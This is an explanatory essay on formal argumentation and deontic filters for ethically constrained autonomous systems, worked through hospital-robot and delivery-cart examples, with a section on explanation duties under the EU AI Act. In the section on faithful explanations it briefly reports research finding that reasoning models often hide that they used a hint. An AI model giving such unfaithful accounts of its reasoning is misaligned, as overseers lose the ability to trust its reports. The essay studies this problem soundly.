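# Formal argumentation for ethically constrained decisions in autonomous systems

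## Background: agents, moral constraints and arguments

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a delivery cart, care robot or trading program, that selects its own actions while it runs, without a person approving each one. Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence and logic. A program that uses it stores reasons as separate arguments, records which arguments conflict, and works out which ones can be accepted together. Some researchers propose to govern autonomous systems this way. The system would build arguments from moral principles and the facts it has, settle the conflicts, and act only as the outcome allows. People could later read the same arguments to find out why the system acted as it did.

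### How an agent decides

At any given moment an agent has a set of options, the actions open to it just then. It also has a goal, which its designers write down as a utility function U. The function gives a number to every state the world might end up in, high for good states and low or negative for bad ones. The agent rarely knows for certain which state an option will lead to, so the standard method multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, start from this method too. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

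EU(φ | θ) = Σ P(ω | θ, φ) · U(ω)

Here φ is an option, θ is everything the agent knows, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes ω. This sum is the option's expected utility. The agent computes it for each option and chooses the one with the highest value. If several options tie, it picks one at random.

The probability in the formula allows for uncertainty about both the present state of the world and the effects of the agent's action. For each present state that fits θ, the agent multiplies the probability of that state by the probability that φ leads from there to ω, then adds the products.

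Suppose a delivery cart in an office building has to bring a parcel to a meeting. Arriving on time has utility 10 and arriving late has utility 0. The short corridor is clear with probability 0.8, and when it is clear, the cart arrives on time with probability 0.9. If boxes block the corridor, the cart is always late. The probability of arriving on time is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the short corridor has an expected utility of 7.2. The long corridor gets the cart there on time with probability 0.6, for an expected utility of 6, so the cart takes the short one. If the short corridor were clear with probability 0.6, its expected utility would be 5.4 and the cart would take the long one.

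### Constraints instead of a moral theory

Now suppose that one trip in a thousand down the short corridor ends with the cart knocking somebody over, and that the designers count this as a loss of 500. The risk lowers the short corridor's expected utility by 0.5, to 6.7, which is still higher than the long corridor's 6. If the designers raise the penalty to 2,000, the cart takes the long corridor. But if somebody later doubles the value of punctual delivery, the short corridor is ahead again, at 12.4 against 12. A constraint such as "do not use the short corridor while people are walking in it" instead removes the option before the cart compares any utilities, so the option stays excluded however highly punctuality is valued.

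Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral limits into machines. Its aims range from restrictions like the one on the cart to artificial agents that deliberate about right and wrong as people do. Baum and colleagues work at the modest end of this range. They want what they call ethically constrained instrumental decision-making. "Instrumental" means that the agent looks for the best means to an end somebody else has set. Principles limit this search, and they are formal enough for people to get guarantees about the agent's behaviour. The agent can do its job within those limits without a complete moral theory.

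They grant that tuning the utilities might be all there is to machine ethics if the machine were a full moral agent and if consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong, were the correct morality. They reply that autonomous systems are not full moral agents and that consequentialism is not universally accepted. This seems right, though the practical case for explicit rules may be stronger. A hospital manager or a regulator can read a rule and object to it, but they can learn very little from a table of penalties until somebody calculates the results for the situation they are worried about.

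The usual classification of ethical agents comes from *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006). *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) repeats it with more examples. Any machine whose actions do good or harm is an ethical impact agent, whether or not anyone intended the effect. Moor's example is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the demand for enslaved boys as riders. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design as fixed reactions. For example, a cash machine checks the account and caps the daily withdrawal, and a cockpit alarm sounds when the ground is close. An explicit ethical agent has general principles, or at least acts as if it had them, and applies them to particular situations, including those where the principles conflict. Full ethical agents, typically normal adult humans, also have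 consciousness, intentionality and free will.

The cart with a penalty in its utility function is an implicit agent. The cart with the corridor rule is harder to classify. A single fixed prohibition is little more than the cash machine's withdrawal cap, and Moor allows that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. A design is closer to explicit when it has several principles that can conflict and a procedure for resolving the conflict. Argumentation is a candidate for that procedure. An ethically constrained agent can therefore be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense while remaining far from a full one. This is roughly what Moor wanted the field to aim for, since he thought full agents were too ambitious a target for the time being and implicit agents too modest.

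In his 2007 article, Moor proposed testing a robot's moral competence empirically, by comparing its decisions with human judgments or by asking it for justifications. Since people disagree about moral standards, he expected the justifications to be the better evidence. A robot that decides by arguments could provide them, although a persuasive justification is worth little if it misreports how the robot decided. Moor also distinguished being competent to make a decision from being permitted to make it. Even if a robot were able to choose a woman's next meal, she could rightly insist on choosing for herself. Speith's *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability* likewise lists the undermining of human autonomy among the risks of machine ethics research.

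### A robot in a hospital

The objection Moor took most seriously was that computers lack common sense and cope badly outside well-defined domains. Baum and colleagues use an example from within a well-defined domain and deliberately keep it small, so that one can follow every step of a decision.

A medical care robot looks after up to three patients, each in a separate room (R1, R2 and R3). Hallways connect the rooms to one another and to a charging station. The robot uses one unit of energy for each unit of distance it travels, and its battery will eventually run out unless it recharges. Once charging begins, it continues until the battery is full, so the robot cannot interrupt it to attend to a patient.

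A patient may send the robot a request at any time. Each request is for a task, which can be anything from fetching a glass of water to reanimation (reviving a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped). Every task has a priority, but the request does not include it. The designers left it out on purpose, because patients who could declare their own urgency would be tempted to declare everything urgent. The robot instead has probabilities for the tasks that a request may involve.

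The robot has the correct values in memory for everything else that matters: the time of day, its position, its energy level, the energy each trip uses and the requests in its queue. When it has to decide, it can either answer the request (AnsReq in Baum and colleagues' notation) or recharge (Charge).

Baum and colleagues simplify the robot's task by assuming that its probabilities are justified, for instance by past statistics. They leave aside cases in which nobody has a sound basis for a probability, which would be common on a real ward. The example is still useful because it isolates the difficulty of deciding what to do when the morally right action depends on the one thing the robot cannot see.

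### Arguments, attacks and extensions

An autonomous system that receives a request when its battery is low has a reason to recharge and a reason to answer, and new information could tip the decision either way. Such reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that a further premise can force the reasoner to give up a conclusion, which never happens in a mathematical proof. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave the theory of it that most later work builds on. He began from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and tried to state exactly what having the last word means.

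Dung defines an argumentation framework as a pair (AR, attacks). AR is a set of arguments, and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs of arguments, where (X, Y) means that X attacks Y. A diagram of the framework has a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack. Dung leaves out the content and structure of the arguments. Structured argumentation adds both by building each argument from premises and rules. The following definitions depend only on the attacks.

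- A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S defends an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some argument in S attacks that attacker. (Dung's own phrase is that X is acceptable with respect to S.)
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends every one of its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
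- The grounded extension is the least fixed point of the function F that takes a set S to the set of all arguments S defends. In a finite framework one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying F again and again until nothing changes.

The first application of F yields the arguments that nothing attacks, since the empty set defends only those. The second adds whatever these arguments defend, and so on. The grounded extension is thus the cautious choice, and Dung calls it sceptical. He calls the preferred extensions credulous, because each is a defensible set of arguments that is not contained in any larger one. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, though either may be empty.

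For the robot, take two arguments:

- A: charge, because the battery is low.
- B: answer, because a life may be at risk.

The robot cannot do both at once, so A attacks B and B attacks A. Every argument has an attacker, so F applied to the empty set returns the empty set, and the grounded extension is empty. The set {A} is admissible because A attacks its only attacker, B, and {B} is admissible for the same reason. Since {A, B} is not conflict-free, the preferred extensions are {A} and {B}.

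Now the robot learns something about the request, and a third argument enters:

- C: the request is for water, so no life is at risk.

C attacks B, and nothing attacks C. The first application of F gives {C}. This set defends A against B, its only attacker, so the second application gives {A, C}. A third application changes nothing, so {A, C} is the grounded extension. It is also the only preferred extension, since no admissible set can contain B when nothing attacks C, and so the robot should charge.

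Let a fourth argument, D, be "the request for water came an hour ago, and this is a new one". D attacks C, and nothing attacks D. The grounded extension becomes {D}. The preferred extensions are {A, D} and {B, D}, so the choice between charging and answering is open again.

Dung's own opening example has the same structure as A, B and C. Two people whose countries are at war dispute who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for refusing to recognise his. The second replies that the first's government refuses recognition too. The first then says that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal, and if the exchange stops there, he wins. The framework does not check whether the winning argument is true. If C came from a faulty microphone, A would still prevail until somebody supplied an argument against C. The retrospective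 article *On the acceptability of arguments … 25 years later* makes a related distinction between accepting and believing. A person may, for example, accept the decision of a supreme court without believing that it is right.

The choice between the grounded and the preferred rule affects what the robot does even where the two seem close. If we keep only A and B and add the arguments M ("stay in this doorway, nothing calls for a move") and N ("tell the nurses that the doorway will be free"), then A and B both attack M, and M attacks N. The preferred extensions are now {A, N} and {B, N}. Both contain N, and the robot will leave the doorway whichever one it chooses. But the grounded extension is empty, so a robot that acted only on grounded arguments would not even notify the nurses.

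The rules also differ in how much computation they require. The grounded extension can be computed by repeating one simple step. Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large framework. This could matter when a robot has only seconds to decide, but it hardly matters in a framework with four arguments.

Neither rule determines what the robot should do when it has only A and B. The grounded rule gives it no argument to act on, and the preferred rule gives it two opposite ones. The hospital example is designed to put the robot in this position, since a request does not include information like C.

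### Where the proposal came from

People were deciding by listing reasons for and against long before computers; Baum and colleagues cite a letter that Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1772. In artificial intelligence, Toni's *Explaining rational decision making by arguing* (2017) dates argument-based decision-making to the early 1990s and the work of Fox, Krause and Ambler. Dung's paper then gave the field a common language by showing that logic programming and several existing systems of nonmonotonic reasoning were special forms of his theory.

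In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon (2003) observed that Dung's frameworks show which positions on a practical question are defensible, but often not which of them to prefer. He therefore let the success of an attack depend on how an audience ranks the values behind the two arguments.

Amgoud and Prade argued in *Explaining Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty by Argumentation* (2006) that decision theory reduces the whole process to one formula, which does not show a user why one alternative is better than another. The delivery cart's expected utilities of 7.2 and 6, for example, show which option ranks higher but not why. Their *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* (2009) sets out a general framework with two steps. The decision-maker first builds arguments for beliefs and for options and evaluates them by rules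 of the kind Dung had defined. It then uses the accepted arguments to compare the options in pairs. A comparison may use only the arguments in favour, only those against, or both, or it may merge them into a single overall argument. The framework also divides the decision-maker's preferences into goals to pursue and outcomes to avoid.

Amgoud and Prade had a framework for decisions in general. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2018), in *From Machine Ethics to Machine Explainability and Back*, addressed moral constraints and explanation together, and their 2019 paper formalized the idea further. They thought one procedure could serve both purposes. If the robot reaches its decision through arguments from moral principles, an explanation can be built from the stored arguments instead of being invented afterwards. They present the result as a first version. The hospital robot is its only worked example,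 and the 2019 paper leaves open how much computation the procedure would need and how to turn the stored arguments into an explanation that a patient or nurse could use.

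## What such a design is required to do

Baum and colleagues introduced the hospital robot to find out what people should demand of a machine that acts under moral constraints. They demand that the robot never do certain things, that it still get its work done, and that people be able to learn certain things about its conduct. Later researchers and the European Union's lawmakers have added further demands.

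### Requirements on conduct

The designers must write the moral limits as *explicit principles*. A reviewer should be able to see when each principle applies and which options it permits, and work out by hand what follows in a given situation. The delivery cart's penalty of 500 for knocking somebody over does not meet this requirement. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla et al., 2026) describes a "flattening problem", in which developers merge an agent's goals and its moral limits into a single policy, the function that selects its actions. Nobody can then test the moral part separately, and limits that a network has learned only implicitly tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.

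Baum and colleagues also want hard guarantees, before the system goes into service, that certain acts will never happen. This requires a proof or an exhaustive check that no situation in the designers' model leads to the forbidden act. A single counterexample refutes the guarantee, so even a long run of clean tests does not establish it. Even a sound proof covers only the situations in the model. A robot proven never to enter a lift it believes to be occupied will still enter an occupied one if its camera fails to detect the passengers.

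Researchers in argumentation ask for *consistency*, which they have formalised as postulates. An agent should never accept conclusions that cannot all be true, or obligations that it cannot all fulfil. Otherwise it could cite accepted arguments both for answering a request and for ignoring it. A framework that records only conflicts between pairs of arguments can miss an inconsistency. Suppose three patients have asked for help and the robot's battery holds enough energy for any two visits but not for all three. No two visits conflict, so the framework contains no attacks, and the robot accepts all three obligations even though it cannot fulfil them all.

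*Liveness* means that the agent always has at least one permissible option. Baum and colleagues derive it from two aims: the system should take only permissible options, and it should never stop operating. To show that a design lacks liveness, a reviewer needs one situation in which the principles rule out every option, which philosophers call a true moral dilemma. Designers could avoid failing this test by adding the option "do nothing" and permitting it everywhere. A reviewer should therefore check whether the principles allow doing nothing in a given situation, such as when a patient's heart has stopped, just as they would for any other option.

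The design must also ensure *sound behaviour with incomplete knowledge*. Baum and colleagues let the principles refer to facts the agent may not know, because laws and social norms do not depend on what a particular machine can sense. But a robot that never learns a request's priority cannot directly apply the rule "answer high-priority requests". It also needs a procedure for deriving what it may do from what it knows. A reviewer can test this procedure by changing only the probabilities. If the chance that a request is for reanimation rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the case for answering should not get weaker. A design also fails if it rules out a possibility merely for lack of information.

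Baum and colleagues want the constrained system to show *continued usefulness* for its task, because a robot could avoid breaking most principles by never leaving its charging station. The natural test is to run the same agent with and without the principles and compare its performance, as Jahn and colleagues plan to do for their own architecture. The hospital should decide how much loss of performance is acceptable, preferably before it sees the results.

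Finally, the agent must reach its decision *in the time available*, even in the worst case and on the hardware it carries. A correct decision to resuscitate someone is no use if it comes ten minutes late. Baum and colleagues' procedure goes through every combination of tasks that the open requests could be for. If each request could be for any of ten tasks, three requests give 1,000 combinations and six give a million.

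### From trust to explanation

Some researchers think people could reasonably trust a robot that met all these requirements. Baum and colleagues disagree about systems that act on imperfect information.

Baum and colleagues start from the gap between the principles and the robot's knowledge. The principles refer to the facts, but the robot has only probabilities, so even a flawless robot will sometimes do what the principles forbid. Suppose the robot receives a request, puts the probability that it is for water at 0.95, and goes off to recharge, but the request was for reanimation. A nurse who sees the robot roll away from a dying patient cannot tell whether it reasoned well and was unlucky, whether a sensor had failed, or whether the manufacturer had ranked battery life above patients. Baum and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, where even experts struggled to understand what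 the software did and it mattered whether the cause was misconduct or malfunction. To tell such causes apart, people need to know the reasons on which the system acted. Explanation is therefore a separate requirement, and without it, they argue, people may reject even systems that would do a lot of good.

One can reply that people trust many machines that nobody has explained to them. Few passengers know how a lift's controller works, but they know lifts hardly ever fall. A hospital could likewise log what each request turned out to be for and how the robot responded. If the robot neglected fewer emergencies across 100,000 requests than the nurses on the same wards did, the hospital would have a good reason to rely on it, even without explanations.

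This reply is convincing for frequent tasks whose outcomes people can observe, but much weaker for rare ones. If the robot has handled thirty requests for reanimation without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost one in ten, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The record also loses much of its value whenever somebody changes the principles or retrains a component. And a low failure rate does not help a bereaved family find out whether their case came from bad luck or from a defect that will recur.

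Schmidt, Baum and colleagues start from moral responsibility. They examine disagreements between an AI system and the human in the loop, the person who works with its output and can depart from it, and hold that explanations in terms of reasons are especially well suited to such cases. This seems right, because a doctor cannot tell from a 98 per cent success rate whether the system took account of the allergy she has just noticed.

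The argument from trust therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Baum and colleagues draw. A good record can justify relying on a system in general, but people need explanations to judge single decisions, especially rare and serious ones. Explanations cannot replace the record either. The nurse could see from the stored arguments that the robot assumed a probability of 0.95, but would need the history of past requests to judge whether 0.95 was right.

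### Requirements on what people can learn and change

*Transparency* applies to the whole system. Before any incident, a person with a legitimate interest should be able to inspect the principles, their order of priority and the procedure that applies them. A manufacturer that publishes only the statement "patients come first" does not meet this requirement, because nobody could predict the system's decisions from that statement.

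To test *traceability*, a reviewer samples past decisions and tries to follow each one back to the facts, the principles and the people who wrote the principles. If the robot refused to enter a room because of a rule against night visits, and nobody can find out whether the hospital, the manufacturer or the family introduced the rule, the design fails. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose requiring an agent to write down the claim, the evidence and the verdict before it stores a memory or approves a plan. They compare the record to a flight recorder, which lets investigators reconstruct a crash but does not fly the aircraft. They specify a test of the scheme in operation but leave it to future work.

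An explanation has to be both *understandable* and *faithful*, and an explanation can easily be one without the other. Baum and colleagues want a person to be able to arrive at the robot's result independently. One could test this by giving nurses the explanation, changing a detail of the situation and asking them what the robot would do now. Faithfulness calls for a test on the machine. If the explanation cites the low battery, the reviewer reruns the decision with a full one, and if the robot still goes to recharge, the explanation is suspect. (It may still be faithful if some other reason was sufficient too, so the reviewer should also remove the reasons together.)

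Chang and Chang collect evidence that the written reasoning of language models often fails in this respect. They cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models that had used a hint revealed this less than half the time. Baum and colleagues see the same danger in deriving arguments from an opaque system's behaviour afterwards.

The last requirement is *openness to challenge and correction*. Jahn and colleagues object that when a policy has no explicit moral structure, the people it affects have nowhere to direct a complaint. Their design includes a "moral advisor", a person, committee or other authority that can tell the agent which act was wrong, why, and what it should have done instead. In their example, a patient tells a therapy assistant built on a language model that he is going to the park to hurt himself. The assistant does nothing, because its only relevant rule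 protects data about his location. The advisor objects, and the assistant gains a rule to report foreseeable harm that takes priority over the privacy rule.

A reviewer can check whether an accepted objection changes the next similar decision and leaves unrelated decisions unchanged. But not everyone should be able to change the rules. A patient who could edit the priorities would be as tempted to misuse that power as one who could mark his own requests urgent.

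### Law and standards

The EU's AI Act covers some of these requirements. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, such as a hospital that uses it. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of those duties.

| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
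|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Providers build high-risk systems that log events automatically | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 13 | Providers make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14 | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
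| Article 50 | Providers ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026, with a complication |

The 2027 date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Article 50 is about disclosure, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give advice on it. A robot can satisfy Article 50 by announcing that it is a robot, without giving reasons for what it does.

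Article 86 comes closest to requiring the explanations that Baum and colleagues want. If a deployer relies on an Annex III system for a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can demand a clear account of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026), the Omnibus did not change the Act's general application date, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that it has nothing to explain until then, and it is unclear whether a court would agree.

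It is also unclear how much a deployer has to explain. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) works through a credit-scoring example, finds the usual methods of generating explanations inadequate, and argues for "justifiable AI" and a broad reading of the word "explanation". An agent that stored its arguments would be well placed to provide what a broad reading requires.

The Act covers the hospital robot unevenly, depending on its classification and use. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) confirms that medical devices stay within the high-risk regime, so Articles 12 to 14 will apply in 2028 if the robot counts as a high-risk medical device. Its patients would still have no right under Article 86 unless the robot also had an Annex III use, such as emergency triage. If it is high-risk only as machinery, almost none of the Act applies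 to it directly, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products that other safety laws govern.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a stronger right to challenge decisions. Where it permits a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected may demand human intervention and contest the decision (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

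IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is closer to an engineering test. It defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a decision, in a form meaningful to the recipient, which covers both faithfulness and understandability. It sets separate levels from 0 to 5 for groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, level 3 requires a brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did, and level 4 requires an answer about what it would do in another situation. An argument-based agent could in principle reach level 4 by rerunning its procedure on the hypothetical facts.

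### Requirements that pull against each other

A complete record is rarely short enough to use as an explanation. With three open requests and ten possible tasks for each, the robot has 1,000 cases to go through, and if two principles apply in each case, it stores 2,000 arguments before it has weighed any of them. A nurse has perhaps ten seconds to take in an explanation. "It went to recharge because the request was probably for water" is short and true, but it omits the 5 per cent chance of something worse, which may be what she would have objected to. The designers can keep the full record and derive the summary from it by a published rule, so that a reviewer can compare the two, but somebody still has to decide what the rule leaves out.

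Requiring consistency can hide a disagreement between the parties. Suppose a family has asked the robot not to wake their father at night, while hospital policy calls for a check every four hours. When a check falls due at night, the robot cannot follow both norms. If the designers delete the family's norm for consistency, the family will never learn that the hospital overruled them. It is better to require consistency only among the arguments the robot accepts, and to record each defeated argument, who made it, and which argument defeated it. But if neither norm has priority, the robot must still wake the man or let him sleep, and justifying either choice will make the dispute look more settled than it is. In such a tie, Jahn and colleagues' moral module passes both options to another component, which chooses between them. This keeps the conflict visible, but a moral question may then be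 decided according to the agent's own task.

*Guarantees* also conflict with *sensitivity to probability*. If the robot must answer whenever there is any chance that a life is at risk, it will answer every request until its battery is empty, because every request carries some such chance. If it instead multiplies each principle's weight by its probability, a principle with weight 100 and a probability of 0.001 contributes 0.1, and a principle with weight 1 and a probability of 0.999 easily outweighs it. Baum and colleagues accept that, under their own procedure, nobody could verify that the robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is the slightest hope. A threshold, such as "answer if the chance exceeds 1 per cent", restores a limited guarantee, but it covers only the robot's estimate of the chance, and the robot would treat 0.9 and 1.1 per cent as entirely different situations.

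The conflict between *guarantees* and *liveness* arises even when the robot knows everything. Suppose the principle is "never leave a request for reanimation unanswered", and two patients in different rooms need reanimation at the same time. Going to either room breaks the principle, and so does recharging. The designers can weaken the principle, which ends the guarantee, or let the robot halt. Baum and colleagues would give up liveness in autonomous weapons and trading systems, where people demand stricter guarantees. A trading program that stops may cost its owner money, but if the hospital robot stops, both patients go without help.

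## Moral principles as a filter on the agent's options

How the hospital robot's principles combine determines whether it ever has to stop, and Baum and colleagues give an exact rule for combining them. They begin with an idealised robot that knows everything about its situation. For this robot, morality can work as a filter that removes the impermissible options, and the robot chooses from the rest.

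### Principles and their ranks

Let ω stand for a complete state of the world and Φ for the set of options. A principle ψ is a conditional, "if c, then o", where c is a condition on the state and o ranks all the options in Φ, with ties allowed. Perm(ψ, ω) is the set of options that ψ permits in ω. If c is true in ω, this set contains only the options that share the top rank. If c is false, it contains every option. For example, a principle for patients who need reanimation might rank answering the request and calling staff jointly at the top, with recharging below them. Baum and colleagues say that a principle "has grip" in a state if it removes at least one option there.

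The filter never uses the lower ranks. *Building Bridges for Better Machines* (Speith, 2023) drops them from the revised model, so a principle returns only the set of options it permits.

Designers also rank the principles themselves. They sort them into classes, treat the members of a class as equally important, and put the classes in a strict order. Speith's example is that one ought not to lie and ought not to murder, but that somebody who has to do one or the other should lie. The principles together with this order form the principle structure. In a given state ω, the deontic filter works as follows:

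1. Find every principle that has grip in ω.
2. Keep only those in the highest class that has such a principle. Call this set Ψmax(ω).
3. Take the options that all of these principles permit.

In symbols, Perm(ω) = ⋂ Perm(ψ, ω), where ψ runs over Ψmax(ω). If no principle has grip, every option is permissible.

The agent then maximises expected utility over the permissible options only. The order of these steps matters. Suppose that the robot could not reach the charging station after a reanimation, so that recharging has the higher expected utility, but the principles permit only answering. If the robot maximised first, it would select recharging, and the filter would then remove its only selected option. Filtering first leaves answering as the only option to maximise over, so the robot goes to the patient.

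### The hospital robot

For the hospital robot, Baum and colleagues propose a filter with three cases:

- If the task has high priority, the robot may only answer.
- If the task has low priority and the battery could not cover both the task and the trip back to the charging station, it may only recharge.
- Otherwise it may do either.

Speith adds numbers to the example. A reanimation always has high priority and uses 5 units of energy. Tidying up always has low priority and uses between 1 and 5. Fetching water uses 1 and can have any priority. Suppose the patient's room is 2 units from the robot and 3 units from the charging station, and the battery holds 6 units.

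If the request is for tidying that uses 4 units, the robot would need 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 units, so the filter leaves only recharging. A low-priority request for a glass of water needs 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 units, which is just enough, so both options pass and the robot chooses between them by expected utility. If the request for water had medium priority, both options would pass even with 5 units in the battery. Serving the patient would then leave the robot stranded, a risk that the principles do not rule out and that is left to the utility function.

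For a reanimation, the filter leaves answering as the robot's only option. The trip and the procedure together need 7 units of energy, but the robot has 6. Because the first case does not mention energy, the robot would have to set off for a patient it cannot save and run out of power at the bedside. The designers could add a condition that the battery covers the task, or a third option, calling staff. The example was only meant to illustrate the filter, so this is hardly a serious objection to the model. It does show one benefit of explicit principles, since anyone can find the mistake by reading three lines.

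### When no option is left

The first two cases of the filter correspond to two principles, which can never both apply to a single request but can both apply when two requests are in the queue. For example, one patient may need reanimation while another wants a room tidied, which the robot doesn't have enough battery to do. If both principles belong to the same class, one permits only answering and the other only recharging, so no option satisfies both. The robot then faces a moral dilemma and stops.

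Here the designers can put the reanimation principle in a higher class. When two patients need reanimation at once, ranking does not help, since there is no good reason to place one room above the other. It is better to replace the separate duties to each patient with a single principle that, while anyone needs reanimation, the agent must go to someone who does. This principle permits either trip and still rules out recharging.

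Baum and colleagues hold that designers who want liveness must exclude conflicts within a class beforehand. Speith turns this into an axiom requiring that, in every state, the principles in each class all permit at least one common option. The axiom is sufficient because the filter only intersects sets of permitted options from a single class, so principles in different classes may contradict each other. But someone must check every class in every state, and do so again whenever a principle changes.

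In a footnote, Baum and colleagues mention a more permissive definition, which takes the union of the permitted sets instead of the intersection. An option then passes if at least one of the top-ranked principles with grip permits it. In the two-patient case, the union contains both trips and excludes recharging, which seems right. But the union can be too permissive when there is no dilemma. Suppose one principle permits answering and calling staff, and another of equal rank permits calling staff and recharging. The intersection contains only calling staff, which satisfies both principles. The union contains all three options, so the two principles together exclude nothing.

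A designer could use the union only when the intersection is empty, or could treat principles as preferences, as *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) does for a simulated rescue vehicle. Before each step, the paper's "deontic" agent checks whether another action would lead to a morally preferable state, such as one outside a hazard zone. If so, it switches to that action; otherwise it goes ahead as planned. This agent never runs out of options, but it isn't guaranteed to stay out of hazard zones. The lower ranks that Speith dropped could serve a similar purpose by identifying the least bad option when none is permissible.

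Excluding conflicts in advance is preferable wherever the designers can check every state, because it is the only one of these methods that preserves liveness without weakening any top-ranked principle. The designers probably cannot check every state for a robot on a real ward, so it will also need a fallback.

### Lower-ranked principles

A less obvious defect is that the filter uses only the highest class with grip, even where the agent could easily comply with the others too. Suppose the top principle permits only answering or calling staff, and a lower-ranked one permits only calling staff or recharging. Calling staff would satisfy both principles, but the definition leaves answering as an option too. If answering has the higher expected utility, the robot breaks the lower principle for no moral reason.

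Dropping lower-ranked principles whenever a higher-ranked one applies can have strange effects. Suppose the delivery cart has a high-ranked principle against using the short corridor while people are walking in it, and a lower-ranked one against using the goods lift at night. On a quiet night only the second principle applies, and the lift is forbidden. If somebody then steps into the short corridor, the first principle applies, the filter drops the second, and the lift becomes permissible. Any guarantee about the lift therefore depends on whether a higher-ranked principle applies, even one unrelated to the lift.

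Speith offers a "hard deontic filter" that avoids this. It starts with the options that the highest class permits, intersects them with those that the next class permits, and continues down the order until a further step would leave nothing. In the first example it leaves only calling staff, and in the second it keeps the lift forbidden. (The printed pseudocode takes a union at each step, which could only enlarge the set. The accompanying text makes clear that Speith means an intersection.)

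This version also fits Speith's illustration better. He presents Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as a model for ranked principles. Asimov's second law requires a robot to obey human orders except where they conflict with the first law, which forbids harming people. Under the basic filter, a robot could disregard every order as soon as the first law excluded a single option.

The hard filter still stops too early. Suppose the second class permits only recharging, which the first class has already excluded, and the third class permits only calling staff. The procedure halts at the second class, although the robot could have complied with the third. Skipping any class that cannot be satisfied would be a simple fix.

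### Could rewards do the same job?

Baum and colleagues argue that designers cannot replace this machinery with an adjusted utility function and get the same behaviour. In their example, a robot is in a room with a patient who needs reanimation. It has enough energy for the procedure but not for the trip to the charging station afterwards, and it is fairly certain that other patients will need reanimation later.

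Suppose a rescue is worth 100 and a flat battery carries a penalty of 50. Helping now yields 100 − 50 = 50. If the robot recharges first and expects two later emergencies, each with probability 0.9, recharging yields 180, so it leaves to recharge. Putting a higher value on life would not correct this, because recharging is expected to save more lives. If a rescue is worth 1,000, helping now yields 950 and recharging yields 1,800, so the advantage of leaving grows from 130 to 850.

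Baum and colleagues say that at least some ethicists would hold that the robot ought to save the patient in front of it. They add that even someone who accepts the arithmetic should not build a robot that follows it, since people who saw the robot turn away would stop trusting it. This second point is weaker, because a loss of trust is itself a consequence. Designers could enter it in the utility function as a loss of 200. With the original numbers, the value of recharging would then fall to −20 and the robot would stay.

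A more general reply is that designers can penalise the act of leaving instead of its results. Let V be 1 for an option that the principles forbid in the present state and 0 for one they permit. The agent first compares options by V and considers expected utility only among those with the lowest V. This is a lexical ordering, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. As long as some option is permissible, the agent chooses exactly as it would if it filtered the options and then maximised expected utility. If none is, every option has V = 1, and the agent takes the one with the highest expected utility instead of stopping. A finite penalty is also enough if it exceeds the largest possible difference in expected utility between two options. In the first version of the example that difference is 130, so a penalty of 131 keeps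 the robot in the room.

The penalty must apply only to the agent's current choice. If it also covers violations the agent might commit later, the robot may leave one patient to avoid having to leave two others, which is the original problem again. Still, the reply refutes the claim that no assignment of utilities would work. That claim holds for utilities that measure results, such as lives saved and batteries drained, but not for every function a designer could write. Baum and colleagues themselves consider giving some principles infinite weight when they discuss uncertainty.

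But to define V, the designers must first state which options are impermissible in which situations. Those statements are already the principles, so the designers only have to decide whether to keep them as readable rules or convert them into numbers. Rules are easier to check, as the example of the reanimation without enough energy showed. Rules also make guarantees easier to establish in advance, because a reviewer can verify the filter without looking at the utility function. A finite penalty has the same weakness here as it did for the delivery cart. When a rescue is worth 1,000, the difference in expected utility is 850, and the penalty of 131 no longer keeps the robot in the room.

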